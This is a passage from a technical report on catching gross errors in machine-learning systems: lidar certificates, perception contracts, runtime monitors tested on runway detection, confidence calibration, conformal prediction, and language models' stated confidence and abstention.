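Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The checker let the car drive through the confetti when the way ahead was clear. When they made the main system wrongly filter out the cables, the checker blocked the car. The checker was 32 lines long, short enough to prove correct by hand, while the code that produced the certificates was 2,162 lines, mostly in two general-purpose libraries. They report no failure rates, so the tests show that the idea can work but not how often it would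 fail on a real road.

A lidar certificate catches missed obstacles, but it depends only on size and shape, so it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. A tall, thin pole could also fit between the lidar points. The certificate covers only the lane ahead. In Tempe, a certificate of this kind would probably have remained valid until the woman entered the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. That was too late to stop, by the NTSB's estimate, but early enough to slow the car. Some newer driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, and such a network may not produce any evidence that a simple program could check.

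### Predicting what the sensors should report

The software in Tempe discarded its earlier information about the woman each time her label changed. Jha and colleagues instead propose a perception system that keeps a running model of its surroundings and uses it to predict each sensor's next reading. If the reading is close to the prediction, the system makes a small correction. A large difference, which they call surprise, means that a sensor is wrong, the running model is wrong or something unexpected has happened.

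For example, a car may have been following a van for several seconds when its camera software reports a bicycle, because the van's back doors have a picture of one on them. Ordinary software might replace the van with a bicycle in its model. The proposed system would treat the change as a surprise and look for an explanation, such as a rule that bicycles can't use this road. It could then ignore the camera for a moment, revise its model or move the car to get a better view.

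In Tempe, the system could have kept two possibilities open, a cyclist riding along the road and a pedestrian walking across it. These predict different positions in the next reading, so a few readings would probably have favoured the pedestrian. The method might even reveal an object that the software can't recognise. If an overturned truck hides the cars beyond it, their disappearance is a surprise even if the software has not detected the truck.

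This should catch errors that come and go, but not errors that are always the same. If the software never detects red cars, its model will neither contain nor predict any, so there will be no surprise until it hits one. The Waymo cars that failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix may have had a blind spot of this kind. Jha and colleagues suggest using a few million miles of simulated driving to find such blind spots beforehand, but that works only for objects that someone has put in the simulator. Their paper is also purely conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often surprises would be false alarms in practice.

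### Planning for a limited error

Engineers can also accept that perception will be somewhat wrong and prove that the system stays safe anyway. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a way to do this called a perception contract, which is a set of limits on the perception software's error. The software's real outputs must stay within these limits, at least in some stated range of conditions, and the controller must keep the system safe for any output within them.

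The earlier car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and needs 50 m to brake. If the contract guarantees that perception never overestimates the distance by more than 5 m, the car will be safe as long as it starts braking when the reported distance is 55 m. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated aircraft landing, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers the landing case.

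In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) present software that learns to turn a perception estimate into a range that contains the true value with high probability. They used it to land a small drone on a pad. The drone landed safely when its controller accounted for the whole range, but not when the controller relied on the estimate alone.

Contracts handle ordinary inaccuracy well, but a gross error is, almost by definition, one that breaks the contract, and limits learned from data may not allow for an error that never occurred in the data. Widening the limits doesn't solve this. If the limits had to allow for a truck that looks like open sky, any clear road could have a truck on it at any distance, and the only safe action would be not to drive.

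### Signs and intentions

All these methods work best when the danger is a solid object or a wrong measurement. None of them can reliably catch an error about what something means. A lidar detects a stop sign only as a flat plate on a pole beside the road. If the model reads the sign as an advertisement, the road ahead is still clear, so an obstacle detector does not trigger braking and a lidar certificate remains valid. If the model makes the same mistake in every frame, a check for surprising outputs does not catch it either. A contract can include a margin for a distance overestimated by 5 m, but not for a misread sign. A map would help with permanent signs but not with temporary ones.

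People's intentions are harder still, because no sensor measures them. A checker could assume the worst, but that quickly becomes impractical. Someone standing a metre from the car's path can step into it in about 0.7 seconds at a normal walking pace of 1.5 m/s. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it is certain to avoid hitting that person only if it is travelling at about 5 mph or less. Drivers routinely pass people on pavements at 30 mph because they expect those people to stay there. If a driverless car does the same, both the car and any checker that allows it are relying on a prediction about human behaviour.

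## Can a system recognise inputs that the model will get wrong?

Even when a system cannot check whether a driving model has read a stop sign correctly, it may be able to detect that the model is likely to misread the sign, for instance because the camera is dirty or the sign looks unlike any in the training data. Monitors that look for these conditions work well for broken sensors and badly degraded images, but much less well for ordinary-looking inputs, which models also get wrong.

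### Is the input usable?

The simplest monitors don't involve the model at all. Input validation tests whether the data could be valid, usually with a few lines of ordinary code. In a car, it might include:

- a range check, which rejects a speed of −40 m/s
- a format check, which rejects an image with the wrong dimensions or a missing colour channel
- a freshness check, which rejects a camera frame that is half a second old (at 20 m/s, the car has moved 10 m since then)
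- a sensor-health check, which detects a frozen camera because successive frames are exactly identical

A neural network usually gives an answer whatever numbers it receives, so a fault in the data can easily go unnoticed without input checks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, lists wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the causes of wrong predictions by deployed models. It traces these faults to bugs in the software that prepares the data, or to developers who set no limits on what the model would accept.

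Simple statistics can reveal some subtler problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, describes monitors that learn a camera's normal noise and lighting and flag departures from them, and others that detect water drops in the image. The survey rates these methods as good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but they are poor at finding a new kind of object, or a familiar one in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck.

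A faulty reading can also look valid. When dust or debris blocks a rain gauge, the gauge reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading in most places, so a range check can't detect the blockage. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) compares methods that check each gauge against its neighbours. They detected isolated blockages well but struggled with large clusters of blocked gauges, such as a dust storm might leave, because the neighbours were wrong too. Methods that assessed all the gauges together did better on clusters. If operators wait for several days of readings before acting, they send fewer technicians to working gauges but lose more data when a gauge really is blocked.

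### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort more ambitious monitors into three kinds. They built one of each for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions its designers intended. One such monitor, for aircraft approaching a runway, required the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with limits on its roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify a rule like this in the same way as ordinary code, but it covers only what the system can measure. The ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, which the monitor didn't check because the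 dataset had no weather information. A system may need machine learning to detect fog, and the National Academies point out that its ODD monitor will then make errors of its own.

An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. This one calculated four properties of each image: its brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. For each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that excluded the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejected a new image if any of the four properties fell outside its limits.

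An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the model is failing, whatever the cause. As a neural network processes an image, it produces lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Dario and colleagues recorded the activations just before the output whenever the network correctly detected a runway in a training image. They sorted these lists into groups of similar ones and stored the lowest and highest value at each position in each group. These ranges define a box around the group, and the monitor rejects a detection whose activations fall outside every box. For example, suppose there are only two activations and one box, which spans 2 to 5 for the first activation and 0 to 1 for the second. The monitor would accept a detection with the values 3 and 0.5 but reject one with 3 and 4.

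Researchers often call monitors of this last kind OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues object to the term because activations depend on both the input and the network, so an alarm could mean that the input is strange or that the network has misinterpreted a normal one.

### The runway experiment

The images came from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection whose training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside the limits on the aircraft's position, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest. A model trained on the whole set would have learned partly from situations in which it was not meant to work. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

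They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The model's answer counted as wrong if it missed the runway or if the runway it marked didn't closely overlap the true one. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images by this strict standard, though many of these errors were probably slight misplacements, not gross errors.

The monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor came first, then the OOD monitor, and the OMS monitor checked the result after the model had run. Three measures describe how well they did, each as a share of all images:

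- Safety gain is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitors rejected the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitors accepted the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model was right and the monitors rejected the image.

| Monitors (images per 1,000) | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
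| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| ODD and OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 |
| OOD and OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the model's errors, but they also rejected 39% of its correct answers. Rejecting images at random would reject errors and correct answers in equal proportion, so this is only a little better than chance. The model was wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The OMS monitor was the best at separating errors from correct answers, catching 20% of errors while rejecting 8% of correct answers. The OOD monitor also caught 20% of errors but rejected 19% of correct answers.

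The monitors' combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues argue from this that the monitors complement each other. But three monitors that each rejected a fifth of the images at random would have a combined gain of about 99 per 1,000, almost the same as the real monitors' gain.

The ODD monitor is meant to keep the system out of unapproved conditions, even if the model would have worked well in them. In this test, the model was wrong on 22% of the images outside the limits and 20% of those inside.

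In a second test, the researchers degraded the same images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, making 15 corrupted copies of the test set. They tested only two of the monitors, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same and the ODD monitor could not have detected the change. Each cell in the table gives the results for small, medium and large corruptions. A monitor's residual hazard is the number of model errors minus the monitor's safety gain.

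| Corruption (images per 1,000) | Model wrong | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 281, 451, 605 | 238, 446, 605 | 572, 537, 395 | 66, 128, 204 | 85, 90, 98 |
| Defocus blur | 246, 421, 616 | 73, 421, 616 | 267, 579, 384 | 55, 94, 130 | 82, 116, 154 |
| Fog | 242, 261, 293 | 89, 199, 281 | 311, 587, 666 | 50, 57, 80 | 76, 86, 90 |
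| Frosted blur | 272, 386, 407 | 52, 60, 284 | 144, 134, 433 | 49, 62, 83 | 92, 108, 104 |
| Gaussian noise | 319, 600, 816 | 319, 600, 816 | 679, 400, 184 | 39, 37, 47 | 114, 146, 85 |

The OOD monitor caught every error in six of the 15 cases, but only by rejecting practically every image. With the mildest noise, the model was still right on 681 images in 1,000, and the monitor rejected 679 of those correct answers. With medium frosted blur, it caught 16% of errors and rejected 22% of correct answers, which is worse than chance. Adding the OMS monitor raised the safety gain in this case from 60 to 112.

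The OMS monitor did worst on noise. At the highest noise level, it caught 6% of errors while rejecting 46% of correct answers. It examines the activations behind each runway the network detects, so it probably had nothing to examine when noise made the network fail to detect a runway.

Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images, since these should be rare. But they conclude that such monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, so more sophisticated ones may do better.

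### Novelty is not error

At a more basic level, the OOD monitor raises many false alarms because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs. A model can also be wrong about familiar ones. The car-wash question, for example, uses everyday words about an everyday errand, so a monitor that looked for unusual text would probably not flag it.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much this matters by asking how many of a model's errors even a perfect OOD detector would miss. They started with three standard sets of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets, making 27 OOD datasets:

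- Three of the nine contained new kinds of object.
- Three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images.
- Three contained images altered deliberately to fool the network.

One experiment ran two networks on each dataset and simulated a perfect detector by using the labels that showed which images were unfamiliar. New kinds of object should be the best case for OOD detection, because a network can't be right about a kind of object it has no label for. Even on the datasets with new objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. On the other datasets, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

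A miss rate as low as 7% depends on how many of the test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is right on 93.7% of familiar images, as one of the tested networks was, and wrong on all new objects. A perfect OOD detector would miss about 6% of the network's errors if half the images show new objects, but 86% if only one image in 100 does.

Guérin and colleagues also point out that no clear boundary separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. As they brightened a set of images in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any of these steps could count as the point where the images became out-of-distribution.

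They recommend judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. When they compared six existing monitors on this basis, the ranking differed from the one for detecting unfamiliar images. They also improved a box monitor by leaving out the training images that the network got wrong, so that the boxes enclosed only activations from correct answers. The monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were real stayed at 68%. Dario and colleagues later built their boxes the same way.

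Later studies support the objection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that no common method consistently beat a simple score based on the model's own confidence across a range of realistic failures. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that detectors designed to spot novel inputs are worse than plain confidence at catching an image classifier's errors. These detectors mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the confidence score already reflects. Shin and Kim removed most of this overlap and combined what remained with the confidence score. The combined score did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The gains were largest for weaker networks and could be tiny for good ones.

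A monitor can do much better than out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors if it learns from the model's actual failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well monitors could flag photographs in which an object detector had missed a person. Each monitor was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 50%. On ordinary photographs, three OOD detectors scored between 52% and 54%, while the paper's own monitor scored 92.9%. That monitor compares the detector's activations with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and was trained on tens of thousands of images labelled by whether the detector had found everyone.

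With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather. The monitor's AUROC averaged 80.3% on this material, and the detector found only 34.2% of the people in accepted images, up from 29.1% in all images. A monitor trained on known failures can therefore recognise similar ones well, but it is less reliable on new kinds of failure. Running a second large network on every image may also be too slow for a car.

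### Features that training never needed

Many novelty detectors use the model's own activations, so they can detect only differences that the model has learned to represent. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever separates the two, and its training doesn't reward learning anything else. The National Academies call such networks "lazy" for this reason. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to share some of the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

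Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the two produced very similar activations. A standard detector that measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Sometimes the network does respond to the useful features but then discards them. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that training gives small weights to features that don't help separate the known classes, even though these features could reveal an unknown one. Detection improved when the method used the features from both before and after this weighting. The paper also notes that existing methods detect novelty mainly by the absence of familiar features. Such a detector could easily overlook a strange animal beside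 an ordinary car, because the car supplies plenty of familiar features. It could also raise a false alarm about an ordinary car half hidden behind a wall.

Larger models and more training data improve detection only slowly. To find the best result any detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a network's activations, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of images was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect.

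Developers can also train the model with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An extra class therefore helps only with novel inputs that resemble its examples. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether the novel inputs used to test a detector are representative of those it will receive.

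### One real error in 106 alarms

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In the earlier arithmetic, a model was wrong on 1 output in 10,000 and a guardrail rejected 1% of correct outputs. Suppose that guardrail is a monitor that catches 95% of the errors, which would be far better than any monitor did on the original runway images. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the model's 100 errors and rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 correct answers. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106.

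Even if the monitor caught every error, only 1 in 101 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could reject no more than about 1 in 10,500 correct answers. The monitor is still useful because it reduces the number of errors that get through from 100 to 5. Whether that justifies nearly 10,000 false alarms depends on what the system has to do after each one.

Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more errors than real use does. In the first runway test, the model was wrong on a fifth of the images, and about one alarm in four was real. If the model had been wrong on only 1 image in 10,000, and the three monitors had caught the same proportion of errors and rejected the same proportion of correct outputs, about 1 alarm in 8,100 would have been real. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

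A system can reduce false alarms by responding only when an alarm persists. Operators of rain gauges, for example, can wait a few days before responding. Waiting is less useful in a car, which may have only a second or two to react. Successive camera frames are also so similar that a false alarm may last as long as a real one.

Monitoring may work better when concentrated where errors are more likely. If the model is wrong on 1 image in 100 near roadworks, the same monitor will raise 95 real alarms and 99 false ones in every 10,000 images there, so about half its alarms will be real. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which engineers use hazard analysis to identify situations where an error would be dangerous and then build monitors for those. When they wrote their survey in 2024, nobody had yet tried this for machine learning. The approach would also depend on engineers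 knowing in advance where the model tends to fail.

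## Can the model's own confidence be used to stop it?

Most learned components produce a confidence score with every answer, without extra computation. An image recogniser, for example, gives each possible label a probability and outputs the most probable one, such as "open ramp" with 97% confidence. A system can then refuse to act on any answer whose score is below some threshold. This guardrail removes many ordinary errors, but it is much less effective against gross errors because models often make them with high confidence.

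### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct, as *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) explains. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often overconfident, but that a simple correction called temperature scaling worked well on familiar data, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the number using labelled examples, and a number above 1 makes every confidence score less extreme.

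Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for catching errors. Suppose a model is right on 98% of images and reports 98% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. A confidence-based guardrail works only if errors get lower confidence than correct answers.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Answering only when confidence is high enough is called selective prediction. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. It trades off coverage, the share of cases the model answers, against selective risk, the error rate among those answers. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the same researchers set a confidence threshold for a network that labelled photographs. They could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be among the network's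 top five guesses for 98% of the images it answered, but it answered only about 60% of them.

The following invented example shows how the trade-off can fail. A recogniser processes 10,000 images and gets 200 wrong.

| Confidence threshold | Images answered | Errors among answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 90% | 9,500 | 71 | 0.75% |
| 99% | 8,500 | 21 | 0.25% |
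| 99.9% | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% |

The first threshold removes 129 errors by rejecting only 500 images. But the last six errors are closed ramps that the model classifies as open with more than 99.99% confidence. Raising the threshold from 99.9% to 99.99% rejects 4,000 correct answers and none of these errors, so the error rate among accepted images triples. The system would have to reject nearly every image to remove those six errors.

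A calibration check could easily miss this problem. Of the answers with at least 99.9% confidence, 1 in 1,000 is wrong, which is about what the scores imply. Calibration is an average over many answers, so it can hold even if all the confident errors come from one kind of scene.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) credits to Vovk and colleagues (2005). Instead of a single label, it outputs a set of labels that probably includes the right one. It works as follows:

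1. Choose a target, for example that the set should contain the right label in 95% of cases.
2. Collect labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on, say 999 of them.
3. Score how badly the right label fits the model's output in each case. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 950th as the cut-off. (The new case will be the 1,000th, and 950 is 95% of 1,000.)
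5. For a new case, output every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.92, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 8%. If the model gives 97% to "open" and 2% to "closed", the set contains only "open" and the car drives on. If it gives them 60% and 39%, the set contains both labels and the car can slow down.

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

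where α is the permitted miss rate, here 5%. It holds however bad the model is, although a poor model will produce larger sets. The proof relies on the new case resembling the calibration cases. If all 1,000 cases come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability. A car calibrated in summer and driven in winter may not meet it.

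*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. A 95% target allows 500 misses in 10,000 images. If one image in 10,000 shows a closed ramp, the prediction sets could leave out "closed" every time it was the right answer and still meet the target, because this would add only one miss per 10,000 images. The same could happen with a 99.9% target, which allows ten.

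The average also includes cases in which the system doesn't act. Suppose "open" and "closed" are the only labels and half the sets contain both. Those sets are always right, so all the misses fall in the other half. Up to 10% of the single-label sets, the ones the car acts on, could then be wrong.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that no method can give a guarantee for every individual input without degenerate sets, such as ones that contain every label. Developers can instead calibrate separately for a group they know about, such as closed ramps, but this gives no protection for groups that nobody thought of, and it takes a lot of data. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled closed ramps, because with fewer the procedure returns every label. If one image in 10,000 shows a closed ramp, developers would have to collect about a million images.

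### Measuring a language model's confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. Developers can estimate the model's confidence by averaging these probabilities or by calculating how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. But a model may be confident about each token and still uncertain about the overall meaning, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains.

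Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Lin and colleagues (2022) as early evidence that this can work. Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a variant called P(True), in which the model judges whether its own answer is true and the developer reads the probability it assigns to "true".

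Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The developer samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can check. If q is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

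H = −Σ q log₂ q

With five samples, H is 0 if all five agree, 1.37 if three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, and 2.32 if all five differ. A vote over the samples would return the most common answer unless all five differed, whereas a system using semantic entropy can reject that answer when H is too high.

### How often are models confidently wrong?

Some recent models state their confidence fairly well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers graded the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with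 60% confidence scores 0.36.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, similar to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, was worst at 0.367. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

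Models are more overconfident on harder questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

Users who don't ask for a confidence score can judge a model's confidence only by its wording, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. For instance, "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out that the chief was Geronimo. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were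 wrong. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The wording had an AUROC of only 56% for separating wrong answers from right ones, where 50% is chance.

A more basic limit of semantic entropy is that it detects inconsistency, so it fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The paper tested several methods on two sets of questions, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

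| Method | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |

The result in the last row is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The other two rows are more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could catch a model that is consistently wrong, but in this test they did little better than chance.

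Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. Common misconceptions are a likely source of self-consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 58% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong.

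A different model may help catch these errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and those questions offered few wrong options.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem is how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise models for such tests encourage guessing. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if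 it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. This removes the reward for wild guesses, but a model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 99% would still answer.

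Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). It answers 79% of questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it fails to get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is only 4%. A low share doesn't show that a model knows much, though. It is 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, presumably because it declines most questions.

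### Telling a model when to abstain

Models seem to use some internal sense of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. But models are bad at following a threshold that someone else sets.

Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. When the researchers instead used ordinary code to apply the right threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam under penalties of 10 or more. They still scored below zero, so refusing every question would have earned a higher score.

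*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the wording of the prompt can affect how often a model abstains much more than the confidence threshold does. The study tested four small open models at three stages of training. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A developer who saw only the jump to 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were weighing their confidence against the threshold.

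Training can make models respond to the threshold. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards set a single level of caution, so others tried varying the penalty with a threshold in the prompt. The first attempts failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The usual training method compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

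He and colleagues removed the division and trained a model with 4 billion parameters. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and accuracy among its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Very roughly, the stricter threshold removed 16 wrong answers and 14 right ones out of every 100 questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how this kind of training can collapse, and Moon notes that the result can be a model that always abstains.

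### When conditions change

A confidence threshold chosen in one setting may not work in another. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large comparison of confidence methods on data that differed from the training data. Corrections that developers apply after training, such as temperature scaling, worked poorly on such data. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated.

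*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older image models became much less calibrated as images changed, while current ones stayed fairly stable and became only slightly more overconfident. This improvement in average calibration doesn't show that confident gross errors have become rarer.

Language models have a similar problem with new subjects. Moon set an external threshold using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a required confidence of 75%, the threshold scored worse than letting the models abstain.

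### Which gross errors can confidence catch?

Confidence can catch a gross error when the model also assigns substantial probability to the right answer or to several other answers. This often happens with blurred images, obscure facts and slips that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, semantic entropy would probably have flagged the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave.

A confidence threshold can't catch an error that the model makes confidently because of a blind spot or a bad rule. In the car-wash tests, the six failing models' average odds for walking corresponded to confidence levels from 90% to 99.9999%. A threshold of 95% would usually stop the least confident of these models but not the most confident.

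The same model can make the same mistake consistently or only in some trials, depending on the prompt. With one of the two longer prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 6 of 20 trials. If the other 14 answers all recommended walking, the semantic entropy was 0.88, close to the maximum of 1 for two possible answers, which would have given a monitor a clear warning. With the other prompt, the model was wrong in all 20 trials, and if it recommended walking each time, the entropy was 0.

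Developers therefore need to measure how many gross errors a threshold catches, separately from errors in general. In the earlier table, a threshold of 99.9% stops 194 of the 200 errors, an overall miss rate of 3%, but it misses all of the closed-ramp errors.

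## What should the system do when a guardrail trips?

When a guardrail rejects a learned component's output, the system needs a fallback, often within a fraction of a second. The best fallback depends mainly on which parts of the system still work and whether it can safely stop.

### From retrying to stopping

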